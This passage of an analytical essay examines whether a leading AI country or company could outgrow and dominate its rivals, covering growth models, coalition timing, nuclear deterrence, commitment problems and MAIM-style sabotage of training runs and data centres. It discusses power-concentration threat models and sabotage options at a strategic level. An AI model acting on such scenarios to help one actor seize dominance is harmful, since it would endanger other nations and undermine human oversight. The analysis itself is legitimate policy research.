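If factories double once a year, six months is too short for any of them. The United States and China would each need factories that double about every three or four months, which Davidson thinks is hard to rule out. Israel and the company would each need something close to the self-building microscopic machines to which Kokotajlo gives a probability between 5% and 50%. The table is somewhat too strict, because much of the world's capital is houses, roads and old machines that would be of little use in a robot economy. If only a tenth of everyone else's capital mattered, Israel and the company would each need about three fewer doublings.

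A leader that misses the deadline can be overtaken. Davidson points out that if the others still have more capital when their AI catches up, they will build more in the next round and learn more from doing so. Their technology then becomes better than the leader's, and increasing returns widen their lead.

The discussion moved Davidson some way towards Kokotajlo's view. He had counted the company's nine months from when it reached AGI, but later decided to count them from when the software gains run out. By then, the company has much better AI and has had longer to experiment with robots. He would still bet against the company in the version he found most plausible, where it has a six-month lead, $250 billion of physical capital and a robot population that doubles about once a month, then faster.

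Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about physical suppliers. Kokotajlo thought superintelligent AI could get around ASML by hacking it, buying it or paying its suppliers to work for the leader instead. Davidson replied that ASML keeps its most important data offline and in its employees' heads, and that its factories contain many years' worth of its suppliers' output. Going around it would take many months, which a leader with a six-month lead does not have. But Davidson called sabotage perhaps Kokotajlo's strongest argument, because if the leader could stop anyone else from developing similar AI for years, ASML would have no other developer to wait for.

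Follower countries might do better in the industrial stage than in the software one. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI but win the race for industrial dominance, because such regimes might have a structural advantage in building up industry. If so, an American lead in software would not determine which country outgrows the others.

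### Output and nuclear weapons

Even a country that produced almost everything might not be able to dominate the rest. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, objected to Davidson that the American economy is already 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. The United States cannot impose its will on either, because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

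Davidson admitted he had overlooked this. He replied that a country so far ahead economically would also gain a massive technological lead, and would at some point probably be able to destroy its rivals' nuclear forces before they could retaliate. This claim is more speculative than the rest of his argument. Until the leader can do that, a nuclear-armed follower could lose almost all of its share of world output and still refuse the leader's demands.

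### Slow adoption

All of this assumes that AI transforms the economy quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that large economic and social effects will be slow, "on the timescale of decades", as Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* reports. They reason that inventing a technology, turning it into useful products and getting people to use it are separate steps. A review in Jotwell illustrates these steps with a new language model, a legal research tool that uses it, and widespread adoption of the tool by law firms. Most of the progress in generative AI so far has been in the first step.

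New technology can take years to raise productivity. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The Council of Economic Advisers attributes much of 1990s productivity growth to technology that businesses had bought in the 1970s and 1980s.

AI adoption has been fast but shallow. About 10% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2025, up from less than 4% in 2023. By December 2026, a quarter of American businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), though the two surveys may not count the same uses. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of people in one survey used generative AI in May 2026, but only a quarter of those users did so every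 day. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) found that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of the range for the past two years. AI has not yet raised productivity growth much across the American economy, whatever its effect on research inside the labs.

Slow adoption delays the leader as well as its followers. If AI let America's economy grow two percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, America would need about 55 years to overtake all the other economies combined. A six-month lead in AI models would matter very little over that time.

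How well a country uses AI might matter more than who invents it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the countries that rose furthest spread earlier general-purpose technologies through their whole economies, which takes many ordinary engineers. Germany led in chemicals in the late 19th century, but the United States overtook Britain by using machine tools across many industries. Japan led in consumer electronics and important parts of the chip industry in the 1980s, but the United States used computers more widely and stayed ahead.

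The spread of today's AI suggests that followers could benefit in the same way. The Council of Economic Advisers estimates that the United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing power in May 2025, though its data cover only a small part of the total. The United States accounts for only 19% of ChatGPT's traffic, and Israel and Singapore use Claude the most per person. American companies own most of the machines, but people in other countries get much of the benefit from using them.

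Slow adoption by existing businesses would protect followers less if the leader did not depend on those businesses to grow. A company that builds automated factories from scratch does not have to persuade law firms or hospitals to change how they work, although it still needs land, power, permits and materials. National statistics might not show much of this growth until late in the process. A new industry that starts at 0.1% of the economy takes almost seven years to reach 10% if it doubles every year, but less than seven months if it doubles every month.

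## How long would rivals have to form a coalition?

To see how much the timing of a coalition matters, suppose a leader produces 40% of world output and three rivals produce 20% each. Suppose also that, as in Davidson's growth formula, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If the leader grows by 30% a year at first, each rival grows by 15%. The table shows what happens while the rivals stay separate.

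| Years | Leader's output | Three rivals' total | Three rivals relative to the leader | Two rivals relative to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 57 | 71 | 1.24 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 | 73 | 77 | 1.06 | 0.71 |
| 1.7 | 80 | 80 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 100 | 86 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

The leader's output doubles in about 1.7 years, at which point it equals the combined output of its rivals. If the rivals pool their economies before then, they become the larger economy and grow faster than the leader. Pooling later doesn't let them catch up, because the leader is already larger and keeps growing faster.

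All three rivals have to take part, because two of them only match the leader at the start and immediately fall behind. Each rival can therefore demand large concessions for joining, and the leader can block the coalition by winning over just one. Rivals have more time when the shares are smaller. If the leader has 30% and seven rivals have 10% each, the leader has to triple its output to match their total, which takes 2.2 years. Any four of the seven could outweigh it during the first year, but by the end of the second year it would take all seven.

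The window also depends on the leader's initial growth rate. In the first example, it lasts five years if the leader starts at 10% a year and six months at 100%.

Diffusion lengthens the window because rivals that copy the leader's technology grow faster than their own size would allow. If copying closes half of the difference between the leader's growth rate and each rival's, the leader has to quadruple its output to outgrow the coalition, rather than double it, and quadrupling takes 2.5 years. If copying closes three quarters of the difference, the leader has to grow 16-fold, but that takes only about seven months longer because its growth is extremely fast by then. If growth rates were steady, halving the difference would double the window. Diffusion therefore adds the least time when the leader's growth is accelerating, which is when rivals need it most, unless shortages of energy or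 materials slow the leader down.

### How fast states act

States have sometimes formed alliances within weeks, but they have usually needed a year or more.

| Agreement | Starting point | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| British–Soviet agreement against Germany | Germany invades the Soviet Union, June 1941 | Signature, July 1941 | 3 weeks |
| Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines | US controls on exports to China, October 2022 | In force, July and September 2023 | 9 to 11 months |
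| NATO | First secret talks, March 1948 | Signature, April 1949 | About a year |
| European Coal and Steel Community | French proposal, May 1950 | In force, July 1952 | 26 months |
| EU AI Act | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | In force, August 2024 | 39 months |
| Franco-Russian alliance against Germany | Germany lets its treaty with Russia lapse, June 1890 | In force, January 1894 | 3.5 years |

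The fastest agreement had two members and followed an invasion. A leader that pulls ahead economically gives its rivals no such shock, so the peacetime cases are a better guide. The rivals in the illustration also have to do much more than sign a treaty, because they must invest and share technology as if they were one economy. The Coal and Steel Community is the closest match, but its six members pooled only two industries, and the 26 months they took would have been too long for the three rivals above and barely short enough for the seven.

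Technology can change while lawmakers are still writing rules for it, as happened with the EU's AI Act. ChatGPT did not exist when the Commission proposed the Act, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before passing it. The Commission could not fine providers of those models until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

A United Nations process that began with a mandate in 2024 led to a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for much faster action, urging member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. He suggested starting with safety measures, testing and basic oversight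 requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day, he told the Security Council that AI was reshaping security faster than institutions could adapt, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

A year would be very quick for the UN, and just short enough for the first illustration. But the leading countries would help write this framework and could delay or weaken it, so it would not be a coalition against a leader. It might still help followers, because they would learn more about what the leader's AI can do from independent tests and reports of serious incidents.

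If the leader is a company, its own government can act without a treaty, using its courts, police and tax inspectors. So far the American government has chosen to do little. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that President Trump brought together leading executives in September to sign an agreement that focused mainly on self-regulation.

### Do states balance at all?

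History includes some large exceptions to Waltz's expectation that states will balance against a dominant power. In ancient China, six states repeatedly formed alliances against the kingdom of Qin and let them fall apart. Qin conquered all six, one after another, between 230 and 221 BC. Qi, the last to be conquered, had not helped the others.

The best statistical evidence comes from Levy and Thompson's *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), which covers the past five centuries. The paper found that European states often formed coalitions against a power that threatened to dominate the continent, but much less often against the leading sea power. States allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory.

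An AI leader that sells its services around the world would look more like a sea power such as Britain than a land power such as Napoleonic France. Its customers would profit from the trade, and many would see no reason to give it up. But the comparison may not last, because Britain's navy could not occupy France or Russia, while a leader whose AI could design decisive weapons might threaten every country's territory. Countries might then form a coalition against it, as they did against land powers, if they recognised the change in time.

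Levy and Thompson also found that as naval power became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller. In the illustration, rivals can wait 20 months and still combine successfully, but siding with the leader becomes more tempting as it grows.

*The Stability of a Unipolar World* (Wohlforth, 1999) argues that the United States' lead after the Cold War was too large for any state to challenge for many decades. Wohlforth thought American dominance was both durable and peaceful, and that the main threat to it was American withdrawal from world affairs. *Unrest Assured* (Monteiro, 2011) describes this argument as a challenge to the prevailing view, shared by Waltz, that other great powers would soon restore the balance of power.

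No coalition of the other great powers has formed against the United States since then, but China has balanced internally by building up its economy and armed forces. Joshua Shifrinson, writing for the Cato Institute, argues that the United States does face counterbalancing and that economic and military output are only a rough guide to power. He gives extra weight to geography and nuclear weapons.

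So it would be unwise to rely on rivals automatically balancing against a leader. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a Duck of Minerva post by the political scientist Daniel Nexon about his review of four books, similarly concludes that the stronger versions of the theory do not hold up against the evidence.

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 fits neither side of the argument well. The United States neither attacked the Soviet Union nor used the threat of attack to force it out of Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union built its own bomb, while Western European countries, which the American bombs could also have destroyed, asked the United States for an alliance. A leader may therefore leave a temporary advantage unused, and its rivals may be right not to panic. But an American attack would have brought heavy losses and might have failed, so the case is weak evidence about a leader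 that could win with few losses.

### Why a closing window is dangerous

Followers could ask the leader to promise restraint, but the leader will later be free to break the promise. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains how this problem can cause wars. War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some deal that both would prefer to fighting. But a side that is getting stronger cannot credibly promise to honour that deal once it can demand a better one. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that a large, rapid shift in power is the underlying problem in several kinds of conflict.

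An example shows how bargaining breaks down. A leader and a follower are dividing something worth 100 a year for ten years. A war would destroy a fifth of the remaining value, and the winner would take the rest. If they fight now, each side has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 400 to the follower. In a year, the follower's chance will be only 10%, and fighting will be worth 72. The leader will then have no reason to give it much more than that. Even if the leader hands over the entire 100 in the first year, the follower can expect only about 172 from waiting, so it attacks. Both would have preferred an equal split for all ten years, worth 500 to each, but nobody could have enforced it.

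A slower shift would allow a deal. If the follower's chance of winning fell to 48% instead of 10%, fighting a year later would be worth about 346, and a payment of 55 in the meantime would be enough to keep the peace. Bargaining fails in this example only if the chance drops below about 42% within the year. RAND researcher Mazarr expects the slower kind of shift in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that very powerful AI will emerge through many small steps, reach some fields long before others, and take years to produce new goods or usable discoveries. There would then be no single moment when the leader could gain complete dominance or when its rivals had a last chance to prevent it.

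The follower's choice also depends on how destructive war would be. If war destroyed 95% of the prize, fighting now would be worth only 25 to the follower, and almost any offer would be better. Nuclear weapons have this effect. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that advanced AI will not free anyone from the danger of nuclear retaliation. A leader could not rehearse an attack on a rival's whole arsenal under real conditions, and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep their controls off any network. A follower with a secure arsenal would therefore have less reason to attack.

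*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, starts from the opposite assumption. In its version of a nuclear standoff, striking first pays only if the prize is worth more than

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, $D$ is the damage from retaliation and $I$ is the cost of the attempt. If $D$ is 100 and $I$ is 10, the prize has to be worth 22 when $\pi$ is 90%, but 1,000 when $\pi$ is 10%. A secure arsenal thus makes waiting safe. In the paper's AI race, waiting is never safe. If the leader controls its AI, it dominates the follower completely, and if it loses control, the follower suffers the disaster too. Both sides therefore have a strong reason to race ahead.

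That conclusion depends on the loser being unable to retaliate. If Fearon is right, the loser of the AI race still has its missiles, and the paper's comparison is much too bleak for nuclear powers. It fits countries without nuclear weapons better, though most of them could not attack the leader successfully anyway.

Leaders' beliefs may matter more than which account is correct. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume edited at RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, points out that fear of a disarming attack could provoke a preventive strike even if such an attack were technically impossible. He writes that a country can avert such a strike by protecting its AI facilities so that an attack would probably fail, threatening to retaliate, or making peace more attractive to its rivals, for example by sharing technology. The threat of retaliation is weakest against covert attacks, because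 the victim may not know who attacked.

Sharing the technology would address the commitment problem most directly, since a rival that already has it does not have to trust a promise. But such a deal can fail if the two sides disagree about the order of the steps. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international agency control atomic energy, but the US would give up its own bombs only once inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. Whichever side moved first would have had to trust the other to follow, and the talks failed.

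### Deterrence by sabotage

One proposal does not require a coalition. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, suggested that any state able to disrupt a bid for dominance should threaten to do so. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might begin by secretly sabotaging a rival's training runs, then move to overt cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. States that expect this response have little to gain from racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

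Sabotage could give rivals more time even if it failed as a deterrent. Suppose that in the first illustration, one rival stops the leader's growth for a year, starting after a year and a half. The leader would then overtake the other three after 3.2 years instead of 1.7. The one-year halt causes a delay of a year and a half because the rivals keep growing during it. This assumes that the leader does not attack their data centres in return.

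Mazarr thinks the threat is not credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A leader that reached superintelligence before being attacked could also use it to block the attack. And there is no obvious threshold at which to strike. Each side would watch the other with growing suspicion, which he and two colleagues warn could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

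He adds that the analogy with nuclear deterrence is backwards. The two sides in the Cold War avoided direct war because each could retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by striking first. MAIM instead requires both sides to be ready to strike first at any time.

Having hundreds of targets is less of an obstacle to milder forms of sabotage, because a saboteur could corrupt one important training run or cut off the supply of a component instead of destroying every data centre. The Stuxnet worm, which researchers widely attribute to the United States and Israel, ruined about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 without starting a war, but Iran replaced them and later installed many more. A covert attack that delays a leader by a few months would help a coalition that was nearly ready, but would not give rivals enough time to form one from the start.

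Covert sabotage may also get harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is generally sympathetic to cooperation and deterrence, warns that better AI-enabled surveillance and security could protect projects from hacking and other covert interference. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of missile attacks alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default if countries fail to agree on anything better. According to the paper, this arrangement could be stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it. A lead in AI could undermine both conditions, because the leader would have better cyber defences and could hide more of its work.

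In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that the bid for total dominance is the aggressive act and that threatening sabotage is self-defence. They also expect norms to adapt, since mutual assured destruction would once have sounded absurd too. This may be a fair moral argument, but it does not make the threat easier to carry out. If the leader sees its project as an ordinary commercial investment, it will treat an attack as unprovoked and respond accordingly.

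Mazarr would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would gather better intelligence, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and protect its infrastructure so that no attack could disable it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over winning the race or restricting it. These measures reduce the temptation to strike early without requiring a coalition. They work best if Mazarr is right that the change will be gradual. A follower that hardens its data centres but keeps falling behind may be safe only until the leader finds another way to coerce it.

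### Warning signs

Before rivals can respond in any way, they have to notice that they need to, and economic statistics would not warn them well. In the first illustration, the leader's share of output rises from 40% to just under 45% in the first year. Rivals could mistake that for a boom, even though 60% of their time to respond would already have passed.

AI itself should give an earlier signal, because a leader would have better models before it had more factories. The most useful signs are changes in how the leader behaves:

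- It keeps its best models in-house for longer, and the gap between them and the ones it sells grows.
- It moves chips from serving customers to its own research, although it could sell more than it does.
- Its models keep improving faster than its rivals' do after the rivals have automated their own research.
- It starts buying robots, materials and power on a scale that its current sales would not justify.

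Rivals can observe the last of these from outside. Satellites can photograph a new data centre or power station, but not what the chips inside are computing. Detecting the other signs requires information that companies keep secret, and each sign has an innocent explanation. A company might hold a model back for safety testing or because it cannot afford to run it for millions of customers. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than proponents of MAIM acknowledge.

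Outside inspectors could learn things that satellites can't. METR, for example, produced an estimate after eleven weeks at Anthropic, although it needed Anthropic's consent and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence. Governments verified nuclear treaties through their own surveillance and agreed inspections, but AI is harder to inspect because its civilian and military uses look similar. In the RAND and University of Pennsylvania volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that inspectors would need deep access to a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards that make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. This might reveal preparations for an attack, but it would do less to expose a leader outgrowing its rivals through civilian research and industry.

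Sarah Kreps, in the same volume, sees the uncertain period before AI reaches human-level generality as the most dangerous. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be safer because rivals would spend less time guessing. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is the problem because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. Transparency would help rivals see that their time to form a coalition is running out, but a faster race would leave them less of it.

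### The cost of a false alarm

Rivals that wait for certainty may wait too long. *Decisive Economic Advantage* warns that a policy that works while the leader's income is twice the follower's may fail once it is five or ten times as high. Acting on weak evidence has its own costs. Suppose a response costs $C$, has a chance $q$ of preventing dominance, and would avert a loss of $B$ if it succeeded. It is worthwhile if the probability that the threat is real exceeds

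$$\frac{C}{qB}$$

If $B$ is 100 and $q$ is one half, a plan to share chips and research that costs 2 is worth adopting if the threat has at least a 4% chance of being real. Bombing data centres, with an expected loss of 40 including the risk of a wider war, is worth it only if that chance is above 80%.

Waiting for better evidence can make a response less valuable. Suppose that over a year the rivals' estimate of the threat's likelihood rises from 20% to 60%, while the chance that their response would work falls from 50% to 10%. The expected benefit of acting then drops from 10% to 6% of the value of stopping the threat.

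An attack can be based on a mistake. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction, but found no stockpiles. A mistaken attack can also create the threat it was meant to prevent. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq responded with a larger, secret nuclear weapons programme. An AI leader that survived a mistaken attack would probably hide its research, move its data centres underground and stop sharing anything with its rivals.

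The best early measures are therefore inexpensive ones that rivals can reverse. Rivals could agree now on how they would share computing power, which chip supplies they would withhold and what evidence would trigger either step. That would complete the slowest part of forming a coalition, and if the alarm proved false, they would have lost only some negotiating time and a little money.
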